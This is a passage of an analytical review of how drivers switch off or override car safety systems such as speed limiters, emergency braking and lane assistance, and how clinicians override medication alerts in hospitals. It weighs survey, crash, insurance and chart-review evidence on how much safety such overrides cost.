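
In a British study, *Predicting drivers' intentions to voluntarily use intelligent speed assistance systems*, Özkan, Norman and colleagues (2024) asked half of 554 drivers who did not have ISA whether they would turn it on, and the other half whether they would override it. Age, sex and weekly mileage together explained 1% of the variation in intention to turn it on and 4% of the variation in intention to override it. Women were slightly keener to turn it on, and older drivers were slightly less inclined to override it.

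Those figures rose to 76% and 59% when the model also included people's attitudes, their sense of what others would think, and how much control they felt they had. Attitudes accounted for nearly all of the increase. But the researchers measured attitude by asking whether turning ISA on, or overriding it, would be good or bad. People who call something good usually say they would do it, so the high percentages are weaker evidence of what causes people to switch ISA off than they seem. The model did not include past speeding or crashes.

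The answers about particular situations are more useful. On a scale from 1 (less likely to override) to 7 (more likely), needing to accelerate averaged 5.4 and being late 4.8, while unfamiliar or busy urban roads averaged 2.2 and speed cameras 1.9. Drivers expected to override when in a hurry, which is the harmful kind of selection, but to leave the limiter on in busy towns, where it protects the most pedestrians. Those asked about turning ISA on said that penalty points on their licence would make them more likely to do so. The threat of losing their licence might therefore persuade some drivers to use ISA who otherwise would not.

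### How far surveys and dealership checks can be trusted

People who have never used a device are poor judges of how they will use it. In the American survey, 61% said they would leave on a speed warning that beeps or vibrates, but the audible warning was on in only 14% of the cars at the dealerships. Factory settings explain part of that gap. Refusals may also bias surveys. About 2,500 of the 5,400 people the survey company contacted for the ISA study declined to take part, and drivers who resent being told how to drive may have been more likely to decline.

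Dealership checks don't depend on what drivers remember or are willing to say, but they leave some drivers out. Owners who go to a dealer for servicing tend to have newer cars, and those who neglect servicing are never counted. The area around Washington is also richer, better educated and more urban than most of the country. Each of these factors probably makes use look higher than it is. The check also captures a single moment, so it would miss a driver who turns the lane system off only on the winding road home. It works only for systems that keep their last setting. European cars turn ISA back on at every start, so an inspector who started one would find it on even if the owner switched it off on every trip.

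### The missing measurement

No published study appears to link individual drivers' settings to their crashes, insurance claims or traffic violations. Without one, nobody knows whether people who switch assistance off are more dangerous than those who leave it on, or by how much.

The nearest attempt is *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, a study from the American road safety agency. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt read the data recorders of 150 Hondas that crashed between 2017 and 2021. Front crash prevention was on in 149 of them. The lane system was on in 73 and off in 77, with no clear difference by the driver's age or sex.

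Whether 77 is a lot depends on how many Hondas on the road had the lane system off. In the 2023 dealership study, a quarter did. If that was also true when the crashes happened, Hondas with the system off crashed about three times as often as those with it on. But an earlier IIHS check of Hondas found the lane warning off in two thirds, which would mean that cars with the system off crashed about half as often. The crashes happened between the two checks, and the models differ, so drivers who switch the system off could be either much riskier or safer than other drivers.

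Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, used a year of speeding tickets from all of Israel and found more tickets where cars had three common safety systems. Their data have the opposite gap, because they show which systems a car had but not whether the driver left them on.

The IIHS researchers already had most of the data needed to compare insurance claims for cars with lane systems on and off. They photographed each car's identification number and sent it to a sister institute, whose database covers 85% of private car insurance in the United States, to find the age and sex of the person on the policy. If the same numbers could retrieve claims, the comparison would need no new fieldwork. If 6% of drivers made a claim each year, three years of records would contain about 57 claims from the 316 cars with lane systems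 off and 67 from the 372 others, just enough to distinguish a claim rate a third higher from chance.

Such a study would also have to separate the system's effect from differences in how the drivers behave. Researchers could use insurance claims for crashes that a lane system cannot prevent, such as running into the car ahead, if they accounted for whether automatic braking was on. Tickets and crashes from before the driver owned the car would be better evidence of how that person drives.

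## Crash and driving records of cars with driver assistance

Crash databases usually show which systems a car came with, but not whether the driver had them on. Researchers therefore compare all the cars that have a system with all those that lack it. If an owner switches the system off and then crashes, that still counts as a crash of an equipped car. The difference in crashes between the two groups is therefore the overall safety gain, including the effects of overrides and any change in how people drive.

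Crash records are the most direct test of whether override erases the safety gain. If override erased it, equipped cars would crash as often as unequipped ones. But the comparison is fair only if similar people drive both groups of cars in similar places. It also doesn't show how much larger the gain would be if everyone left the system on.

### The newest estimates

The largest American estimates come from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the federal road safety agency. The non-profit MITRE Corporation, which does the partnership's analysis, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states.

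| System | Crashes it targets | Fall in all such crashes | Fall in those with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the car ahead | 49% | 55% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% | 8% |
| Lane warning only | Leaving the road | 2% (not significant) | 5% (not significant) |
| Lane warning and steering | Leaving the road | 5% | 9% |
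| Lane warning, steering and centring | Leaving the road | 4% | 11% |

*Estimates from PARTS. For pedestrian braking, "all such crashes" leaves out those with no reported injury.*

Emergency braking roughly halves the crashes it targets, and few owners switch it off, so override has not erased its safety benefit. Owners switch off lane systems more often, and these systems prevent far fewer crashes.

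To allow for how much each car is on the road, the analysts used a second kind of crash as a yardstick:

effectiveness = 1 − (S₁/C₁) / (S₀/C₀)

S is the number of crashes of the type the system targets, and C is the number in which someone else hit the car from behind. The subscript 1 marks equipped cars and 0 unequipped ones. If equipped cars cover more miles, S and C both rise and the ratio stays the same. But a careful driver hits fewer cars and gets hit about as often, so if careful people buy equipped cars, their caution makes the system look more effective than it is. The analysts adjusted for age, sex, alcohol, weather, type of vehicle and model year, but they had no direct measure of driving style.

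PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked the ratio method against mileage records from 8.6 million vehicles. Emergency braking reduced crashes per mile by 50%, compared with the ratio method's estimate of 48%. Lane systems that steer reduced crashes per mile by 13%, but the margin of error ran from a 25% increase to a 40% reduction. Other drivers also ran into the back of cars with emergency braking 6% less often per mile. Emergency braking does little to prevent those crashes, so the cars' owners may be slightly safer drivers or usually drive on slightly safer roads.

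### Which drivers and roads benefit most

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) identifies the conditions in which equipped cars are involved in crashes more often than expected. It does not estimate effectiveness, but putting its counts into the formula above gives a rough estimate of how effective emergency braking is in each condition.

| Drivers or road | Equipped share of cars that hit the car ahead | Equipped share of cars hit from behind | Rough fall in crashes |
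|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 14–24 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 59% |
| Aged 35–54 | 21.8% | 38.5% | 55% |
| Aged 75 and over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 43% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curved road | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Dry surface | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |

*The last column is calculated from the August 2026 figures of PARTS.*

These rough figures are too high, partly because equipped cars tend to be newer. The same calculation for all drivers gives 57% rather than 49%. The differences between rows are more informative. An earlier analysis that adjusted for other factors found the same pattern by age. PARTS reports that, in that analysis, braking prevented 52% of crashes for drivers under 25 and 35% for those aged 75 and over.

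Drivers under 25 made up 24% of those who hit the car ahead but only 12% of those hit from behind, so they are a high-risk group. If they switched emergency braking off much more than other drivers, the system would probably prevent a smaller share of their crashes rather than a larger one, so there is no sign of selective override by age. On ice, by contrast, drivers who leave emergency braking on seem to get less than half the usual benefit, though some of that difference may arise because equipped cars are more or less common in snowy states.

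### What override costs emergency braking

In the dealership checks described earlier, automatic braking was on in 93% of the cars whose owners could switch it off permanently. If the drivers of the other 7% are no riskier than average, leaving it on in every car would raise the reduction in crashes from 49% to about 53%. If they are three times as risky as the rest, the reduction would rise to about 60%. In that second case, drivers who switch the braking off would remove only about a fifth of the potential gain. The true loss is probably smaller, because few owners can still switch the braking off permanently.

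Automatic emergency braking has also improved. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that these systems prevented 46% of the crashes they target in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

Automatic braking prevents a smaller share of fatal and serious crashes, 42%. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve high speeds and impaired drivers, which the systems cannot handle. Selective override seems a less likely explanation. It would require that drivers in these crashes had often switched the braking off, but front crash prevention was on in all but one of the 150 crashed Hondas described earlier.

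### Why lane systems prevent so much less

In American cars, lane departure warning cut single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes by 11%, and those with injuries by 21%, according to IIHS's *Stay within the lines* (2017). In other studies, it cut relevant crashes by nearly half among trucks in US fleets, and relevant injury crashes by 53% among Volvo cars in Sweden. IIHS estimates that the effect in American cars would have been as large if drivers had always kept the warning on.

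The formula for harm-weighted use can test that claim. Suppose the warning would prevent 53% of injury crashes if everyone used it. A 21% reduction then implies that it was on for 40% of the expected harm. For crashes of all severities, an 11% reduction, compared with about 50% if everyone used it, implies that it was on for 22%. The 2016 dealership check found lane systems on in about half of cars. At that rate of use, drivers who switched the warning off would have to be 1.5 times as risky as the others to explain the gap in injury crashes, and about 3.5 times as risky to explain the gap in all crashes.

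The first ratio is plausible, since unbelted American drivers crashed about 1.5 times as often as belted ones. The second would require much stronger selection. If the two groups were equally risky, disuse would explain about two thirds of the gap in injury crashes and less than a third of the gap in all crashes. Disuse could explain more if fewer people used the warning in the older cars the study covered. In one early check of Hondas, only a third had the warning turned on.

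Other differences could contribute. Nobody knows how often drivers in the truck and Swedish studies had the warning on, so those results may not represent full use either. Truck drivers are professionals, and their employers may not let them switch it off. A warning also works only if the driver can respond. IIHS researchers examined 631 crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated. If a warning could not help these drivers, it would have to prevent four fifths of the remaining crashes to achieve a 53% reduction overall, which seems high. Systems that also steer might help some incapacitated drivers.

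Newer data make disuse a weaker explanation. By 2023, lane systems were on in 87% of the cars at the dealerships, yet PARTS still found that those that steer reduced the crashes they target by only 4 to 5%. If these systems could prevent as large a share of their target crashes as emergency braking does, and override caused the whole shortfall, the 13% of drivers who switched them off would have to be about 60 times as risky as everyone else. If half of drivers switched them off, as in 2016, those drivers would still have to be about nine times as risky as the rest.

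Pedestrian braking also shows that a system can have a small effect without much override. It prevented only 9% of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, even though every car in the study that had it also had ordinary emergency braking, which owners rarely switch off.

PARTS names drivers turning lane systems off as one possible reason for the weak results, especially in early models. If so, the systems should prevent more crashes in newer cars, because more drivers leave them on. PARTS found no statistically significant change between 2015–2019 and 2020–2023 models. But a rise in use from 51% to 87% would increase the crash reduction only from 4% to about 7%, and a change that small is hard to detect.

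The Nissan Rogue provides another test because its lane-keeping steering stayed off until the driver turned it on for each trip. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) found that Rogues with the lane system had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than Rogues without it, compared with a 9% reduction for BMWs. The factory setting made no visible difference, but the Rogue estimate is compatible with anything from 33% fewer crashes to 18% more.

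### Who buys the equipped cars

Lane departure warning appeared to prevent 18% of relevant crashes before IIHS adjusted for drivers' age, sex, insurance risk and other factors, and 11% afterwards. About two fifths of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between the people who had the warning and those who didn't. IIHS could not adjust the fatal crash rate in the same way because there were too few fatal crashes. The unadjusted rate was 86% lower in cars with the warning, which is far too large a difference for the warning alone to explain.

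The bias in the newest data may be even larger. In the August 2026 counts from PARTS, cars with lane warning, steering and centring have about 40% fewer road-departure crashes by the ratio formula. In the 2025 analysis, which adjusted for the driver, the road, the weather and the car, the reduction was 4%. The two sets of crashes only partly overlap, but the comparison suggests that about nine tenths of the raw difference is not due to the lane system. For emergency braking, the estimated reduction falls only from 57% to 49%. A modest error in the adjustment would therefore barely affect the conclusion about braking, but it could double the estimated benefit of lane systems or eliminate it.

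In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024) tried to avoid this problem by using the dates when carmakers added assistance to each version of a model. A luxury version often got it years before the basic one. They assumed that adding assistance did not by itself lead people to choose the luxury version, so its buyers before and after the change should be similar. Using Texas police records from 2010 to 2018, they found that assistance reduced crashes of all kinds by more than half and fatal crashes by about two thirds.

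They point out that selection could run in either direction, since bad drivers have more to gain from a car that corrects their mistakes. They also argue that if careful buyers explained the result, the effect would be larger across expensive and heavy vehicles, and it was not. But a reduction of more than half in all crashes is hard to believe when emergency braking halves only one type. Insurance claims, which cover every type of crash, fell much less. Cicchino cites reductions in claims for damage to other people's property of 8% for Nissan Rogues and 13% for BMWs with emergency braking.

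Carmakers also sell systems in packages. A car with a lane warning often has front crash prevention too, and insurance records don't show which type of crash led to a claim, so it is hard to tell which system made the difference. On the BMWs that Cicchino studied, emergency braking worked at higher speeds if the buyer had also ordered adaptive cruise control. Comparing BMWs with and without adaptive cruise control would have mixed its effect with that of the better emergency braking, so she left BMWs out of her analysis of rear-end crashes.

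### Partial automation on roads where drivers seldom use it

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car centered in its lane, while the driver watches the road. On freeways, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with only emergency braking, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only the ordinary lane system.

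Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation and much of it does not work, and found even larger gaps of 43% and 31%. A system cannot prevent crashes while it is off, so the cars or their owners must have differed in some other way. Owners who paid for the option may drive more carefully or do more of their driving on freeways. Better headlights may also have contributed, since the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark. On freeways, BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with the ordinary lane system, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

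Most drivers use partial automation too little for a crash study to detect much of an effect, so that result does not show that drivers became reckless. In one trial of Volvo's system, drivers used it for an average of 8 to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. Among owners of General Motors cars with a similar system, 28% never used it. If drivers used partial automation for a fifth of their freeway miles and it prevented half the crashes that would have happened on those miles, freeway crashes would fall by 10%. Cicchino's samples were too small to detect a change of that size.

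Comparing miles driven with the system on and off is also biased, because drivers use partial automation less on curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. The miles with the system on would look safer even if it did nothing. Tesla published crash rates that made driving with its version look safer than driving without it. Cicchino recounts that the difference shrank when another researcher adjusted for the greater share of freeway driving with the system on.

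### Do drivers who keep the systems on take more risks?

The clearest evidence of changed behaviour comes from studies that observe the same drivers with a system on and off. IIHS describes a trial in which 40 Michigan teenagers drove Hondas with recording equipment. Researchers switched on collision, lane and blind spot warnings for 20 of the teenagers for eight weeks, with three weeks of unassisted driving before and after. The other 20 drove without warnings throughout.

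While the warnings were on, the teenagers spent more time close behind other cars, and they left more room once the warnings stopped. They may have been relying on the car to tell them when to brake, which fits risk compensation. But with the warnings on, they also drifted or changed lanes without signalling over a third less often. The collision warning was a prototype with many false alarms, so drivers might react differently to a better one.

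The Boston study also compared the same drivers with adaptive cruise control on and off, and they sped more with it on. But they chose when to use it, and may have done so on stretches where they would have driven faster anyway. The difference therefore probably reflects both changed behaviour and the drivers' choice of when to use the system. Adaptive cruise control can also make driving safer. Cicchino cites simulator studies and road trials in which drivers using it left longer gaps and braked hard less often.

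In the studies of everyday driving that Cicchino reviews, people using partial automation did other things at the wheel more often and looked away from the road for longer. Some of them may have switched it on because they wanted to do something else. An experiment with automated parking avoids this problem, because the researchers decided when drivers used the system. IIHS reports that the 31 volunteers spent 46% of their time looking at the dashboard as they approached a space with the system on, before it had begun to steer, compared with 3% without it. The system did change their behaviour, but this may be because they were following the display and not because they felt safe.

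#### Blind spot alerts and urgent warnings

A much larger study used driving records from nearly 200,000 cars that one carmaker sold in 2018 and 2019. Cenying Yang, Ashish Agarwal and Prabhudev Konana published it in *Production and Operations Management*. The Brighter Side of News' *Advanced driving assistance systems can do more harm than good, study finds* gives the main figures.

| Compared with cars without the system | Hard braking | Speeding | Change in speeding per month of use |
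|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot alerts | 6.8% less | 9.3% less | 0.40% less |
| Lane and forward collision warnings | 5.7% more | 5.3% more | 0.32% more |

*Figures from The Brighter Side of News.*

The first two columns could reflect differences between drivers, since people who buy blind spot alerts may already be more careful. The monthly trend is better evidence of changed behaviour, because a fixed difference between owners would not grow over time. Over a year, the trend would amount to about 5% less speeding with blind spot alerts and 4% more with the other warnings. But the two groups might have changed at different rates even without the warnings.

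Agarwal argues that urgent warnings make people react without thinking, while a blind spot alert leaves time to reflect and learn. Speeding and braking records can't confirm what drivers were thinking, but they suggest that compensation depends on the kind of warning, so it would be wrong to assume the same increase in risk for all driver assistance.

The effect on safety appears small. The researchers estimated that the extra hard braking and speeding each reduced the safety benefit of the lane and collision warnings by about 1.7%. However, a study that counts only the crashes a system targets could miss some of this harm, because a driver who speeds more is more likely to hit a pedestrian or skid off a bend.

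Suppose a lane system targets a fifth of all crashes and prevents 5% of those. It then prevents 1% of all crashes, and by the break-even formula given earlier, drivers would cancel the benefit by taking about 1% more risk overall. If emergency braking targets an equally common type of crash and prevents half of them, it prevents 10% of all crashes, and drivers would have to take 11% more risk to cancel that. A small increase in risk-taking could therefore undo the benefit of a lane system while leaving most of the benefit of emergency braking.

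Insurance claims include the types of crash that these studies leave out. Claims fell for the Nissans and BMWs with emergency braking. IIHS also reports reductions of 5 to 23%, depending on the type of claim, for a General Motors package that combines emergency braking with adaptive cruise control and a lane system. Any extra risk that drivers took did not cancel the benefit of these packages. Analysts found no reduction in claims for the few cars that had a lane warning but no front crash prevention. Drivers may have offset a small benefit by taking more risk, or the benefit may have been too small to detect among claims of every kind.

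## Reviews of overridden medication alerts in hospitals

Hospital researchers can often find out whether a doctor had a good reason for overriding a medication alert, whereas crash researchers rarely know this about a driver who switched a system off. The software that warns doctors about their prescriptions, a form of clinical decision support, records each alert and the doctor's response, which researchers can compare with the patient's chart.

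### How an alert fires and how a doctor dismisses it

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied kidney alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. The software first estimated how fast a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. It used the Cockcroft–Gault equation:

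clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85. For example, an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 has a result of about 35. If the result was below 50, the software checked each prescription against a list of drugs that are removed by the kidneys or can damage them. If it found a match, it changed the suggested dose or frequency, or offered a link to another drug. Doctors overrode the alert by keeping the original prescription.

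At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a system introduced in 2015 interrupts doctors with medication alerts when they sign an order. They can dismiss an alert without explanation or pick a reason from a list. At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, the alert is a line of text beside the order, and the doctor can continue without responding to it.

### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers use different criteria for different types of alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules used to judge overrides in intensive care units at Brigham and Women's. Overriding an allergy alert was inappropriate if the patient had really had an immune reaction to the drug, had not tolerated it since and was not being desensitised to it. Overriding a kidney alert was inappropriate if the patient's kidneys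 were impaired and the doctor had not adjusted the dose. The rule for drug interactions was stricter, making an override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in the warning, however rare that harm was.

Two reviewers usually judge each override separately, and researchers report their agreement as kappa, which is 0 if the reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. This shows reviewers applied the rules consistently, but the rules themselves could still be bad.

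Agreement was much lower in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a Seoul study that assessed both the alerts and the doctors' responses. Kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant to the patient and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded correctly. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they did here. Even so, judging whether a doctor was right to override an alert seems harder than most of these studies suggest.

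### How often overrides were appropriate

The most detailed study of harm took place in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's between July 2016 and April 2017. The software showed 24,231 alerts of five types, and staff overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers then narrowed their review to selected alerts that were frequent or potentially dangerous, which left 2,448 overrides in 712 patient encounters. Two clinical pharmacists judged 81.6% of those overrides appropriate.

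An earlier study at the same hospital sampled from 47,449 overrides in intensive care. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covered a whole 793-bed teaching hospital.

| Alert type | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 | Whole hospital, 2009–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 94% | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| Drug interaction | 84% | 82.0% | 62.0% |
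| Patient's age | 57% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 27% | 87.5% | 2.2% |
| Dose | – | 43.9% | – |
| Duplicate drug | – | – | 98% |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | – | – | 82.5% |

*Share of sampled overrides that reviewers judged appropriate.*

The overall rates depend heavily on how researchers combine these alert types. In the 2009–2011 study, the simple average of the four rates is about 66%, but weighting each type by how often it occurred gives 92.3%, because allergy alerts were so common.

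The main figures from Nanji and colleagues also have different denominators. Doctors overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, but only 46.2% of alerts across all six types. About 60% of overrides were judged appropriate in a sample covering all six types. That figure is very close to 61%, the simple average of the six types' rates of appropriate overrides, so the sample probably did not reflect how common each type was. Multiplying 73.3% by the roughly 40% of overrides judged inappropriate would therefore not give the share of alerts that doctors wrongly dismissed.

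A high rate of appropriate overrides can also mean that the alerts are bad. In intensive care, the rate for kidney alerts rose from 27% to 87.5% between the two studies, but the hospital had also changed its software. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the later study concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which doctors often have good reason to give. The old system had no such alerts, so the rate may have risen without doctors getting any better at judging kidney risk.

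Conversely, a low rate of appropriate overrides may involve very few patients. In the later study, staff accepted almost all the age alerts and overrode only 21 of those the researchers examined, 18 of them inappropriately. Reviewers approved of 82% of the overrides of interaction alerts, but that still left about 325 inappropriate ones.

### Why sixfold harm does not mean a sixfold loss

In the 2016–2017 study, reviewers also looked for adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine). Among cases in which the patient received the drug, there were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of organ failure, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

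Most of the events nevertheless followed appropriate overrides. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 events followed. The published rates imply that about 13 of these came after roughly 80 inappropriate overrides and about 43 after roughly 1,555 appropriate ones. If better decisions in those 80 cases had lowered the rate to 2.74 per 100, they would have prevented about 11 events, a fifth of all those after overrides, in ten months across the six units.

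Reviewers were certain that the drug was to blame in only four of the 56 cases. The others had other possible causes; confusion, for example, could have come from the illness itself. In one life-threatening case, the patient already had an abnormal heart rhythm reading on admission, and a doctor overrode an alert about adding trazodone to ritonavir. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later.

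#### The missing comparison

The sixfold figure compares one set of overrides with another, not with what would have happened if the doctors had complied, and it excludes the alerts that doctors accepted. Readers cannot tell from it how many injuries the software prevented or how many patients did worse on the drug the software suggested. Researchers could estimate these numbers better by randomly choosing which alerts to display and silently recording the rest, if withholding the warnings were ethical.

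Some of the difference also comes from how reviewers define "inappropriate". If their criteria are valid, overrides that ignore a real danger should lead to more harm than those that ignore a false alarm. In this study, the criteria also overlapped with the outcome. Of the 50 events classed as serious, 36 were a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The researchers counted a reading above 500 milliseconds as an event, and they judged the override partly by the patient's reading before treatment. A patient who started near 500 was therefore more likely both to have an override marked inappropriate and to cross the threshold, regardless of the drug's effect.

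The reviewers who looked for injuries did not know how their colleagues had judged the override, which removes one possible bias. The two judgements still overlap, because both depend partly on the same heart reading.

#### The orders that never reached the patient

About 450 of the 2,448 overrides were inappropriate, but patients received the drug after only about 80 of those (18%), compared with about 78% of appropriate overrides. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern for high-dose alerts in the same units. Patients received the drug after 20 of 159 inappropriate overrides (13%) and 791 of 1,259 appropriate ones (63%). Pharmacists and nurses may have caught the bad orders, or doctors may have changed their minds. Either way, much of the harm that the overrides could have caused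 never happened. A driver who switches off emergency braking has no one in a pharmacist's role to check the decision.

The high-dose study also recorded too few events to establish that inappropriate overrides were more dangerous than appropriate ones. It reports 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, and describes the difference as highly significant. But the 5.0 comes from one event among 20 patients' orders, while the other ten events followed appropriate overrides. If the two kinds of override were equally dangerous, there would still be about a 24% chance of at least one event among the 20.

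These studies also applied different standards. In the high-dose study, reviewers judged all 70 overrides for the sedative lorazepam appropriate. In the larger study, reviewers judged 23 of the 41 dose-alert overrides inappropriate. Only 18 of the 41 involved other drugs, so at least five of the 23 lorazepam overrides must have been judged inappropriate. The alerts were not identical, but the different standards probably explain some of the difference in appropriateness between studies.

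### Which alerts doctors override

Park and colleagues provide the best check on whether doctors override the right alerts, because they also reviewed the alerts that doctors accepted. They judged only 28 of 382 alerts relevant to the patient. Doctors accepted 13 of those 28 (46%), but only 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones (4%). If the 28 relevant alerts warned of equally serious dangers, doctors kept 46% of the potential safety gain despite overriding 93% of all alerts. Selection helped a great deal here, though with so few relevant alerts the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

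In eight cases, the reviewers thought the doctor was wrong to accept an irrelevant alert. The sample came from 20 medicines with frequently overridden alerts and left out drug interactions, so it probably makes the software look worse than it was overall.

Doctors in the same emergency department were also somewhat more careful with the sickest patients. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed 102,887 alerts and found that doctors overrode 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. They overrode 86% for patients with cuts. But these counts come from computer logs, which can record a delayed override as acceptance. When Park and colleagues checked the charts, they found that doctors had later prescribed the same thing after most of the alerts logged as accepted.

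People with certain variants of the CYP2C9 gene break down some anti-inflammatory drugs slowly, which raises their risk of side effects. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism and 39% for those in the intermediate group. Past use of this kind of drug mattered far more. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken one before and 4% for those who had not. Past use is a sensible reason to override an alert if the patient tolerated the drug, but some harm builds up slowly, so a patient who has had no trouble so far may still be at risk.

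Elsewhere, doctors overrode the more important alerts more often. In one group of outpatient practices studied in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, they overrode 78% of kidney alerts and 29% of duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 82% of the duplicate-drug overrides. About 69% of kidney alerts therefore ended in an inappropriate override, compared with about 5% of duplicate-drug alerts. This is a harmful kind of selective override, and it arises from the type of alert rather than the doctor's character.

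### Whether a few clinicians account for most bad overrides

Prescribers differ a lot in how often they override alerts. Researchers who logged 157,482 responses to outpatient alerts found that the average prescriber overrode 45% of them, with a typical range from 14% to 77%. Of 92 prescribers who received at least ten kidney alerts, 36 overrode at least nine in ten, and nine overrode every one. But differences between prescribers accounted for only 11% of the overall variation in overriding, and about a quarter of the variation for kidney and age alerts. The rest depended on the particular alert, patient or moment.

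Inappropriate overrides can still cluster among a few people, because some prescribers trigger far more alerts than others. Cho and colleagues found that 40 of the 584 prescribers who triggered kidney alerts accounted for almost half of those alerts. The 25 heaviest overriders triggered about a third of the alerts and overrode 95% of them, while the other prescribers overrode about 70% of theirs. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the heaviest overriders' decisions appropriate, only slightly below the 31.6% for ten prescribers who overrode less.

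If about 70% of everyone's overrides were inappropriate, those 25 people, 4% of the prescribers, made about 40% of all the inappropriate overrides, mostly because they received so many alerts. If they had overridden alerts at the same rate as everyone else, the total number of inappropriate overrides would have fallen by only about a tenth. It might still be worth talking to them first because so many of the inappropriate overrides were theirs, but that doesn't mean they were unusually careless.

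Prescribers who override many alerts can still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates and found that 68% were appropriate. *Wide variation and patterns of physicians' responses to drug–drug interaction alerts* (2018) found that five pairs of drug classes accounted for nearly 90% of overridden interaction alerts in a large hospital with about 560 physicians. Override rates and the number of alerts varied more among residents (doctors in training) than among senior staff. The researchers thought some of the variation called for software changes and some for work with individual physicians.

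Experience may also affect how often doctors override alerts. In Seoul, residents overrode 64% of alerts and senior doctors 56%, although one might expect senior doctors to need the warnings less. *The effect of provider characteristics on the responses to medication-related decision support* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2015) also found that doctors in training overrode alerts more often. Doctors who saw fewer than 13 patients a day did too, which a lack of time does not easily explain.

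None of these studies of variation compared injuries among patients whose clinicians override often with injuries among patients whose clinicians override rarely, so it is not known whether the clinicians who override most are the most likely to cause harm. A fair comparison would have to account for how ill the patients were and how many risky drugs they needed.

#### Doctors who report that the warning is wrong

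A doctor who overrides an alert at Brigham and Women's can give "Inaccurate warning" as the reason. Rehr and colleagues examined whether these reports were reliable. Over five months, only 22 of 493 intensive care clinicians gave this reason, for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Of the 93 overrides that involved dose, allergy or interaction alerts, 61 were appropriate.

Reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 overrides of allergy alerts, mostly because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. In another case, the software treated a seafood allergy as an iodine allergy and warned against the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records, so the same false alarms were likely to return.

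The reviewers agreed with none of the 15 reports about drug interactions. However, a warning can be accurate and still describe a risk worth taking. In the larger study, which used criteria that took more of the patient's circumstances into account, reviewers approved of 82% of interaction overrides in the same units. The 15 clinicians may have made mistakes, or they may have made defensible decisions but chosen the wrong reason from the list. Because only 4.5% of clinicians used this reason, the study provides more evidence about the software's errors than about who overrides it.

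### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many irrelevant alerts that they begin to dismiss alerts by habit, including the few that matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes it as a form of automatism. Even a careful doctor who doesn't dislike the software is likely to read a warning less closely after seeing the same pointless one 50 times.

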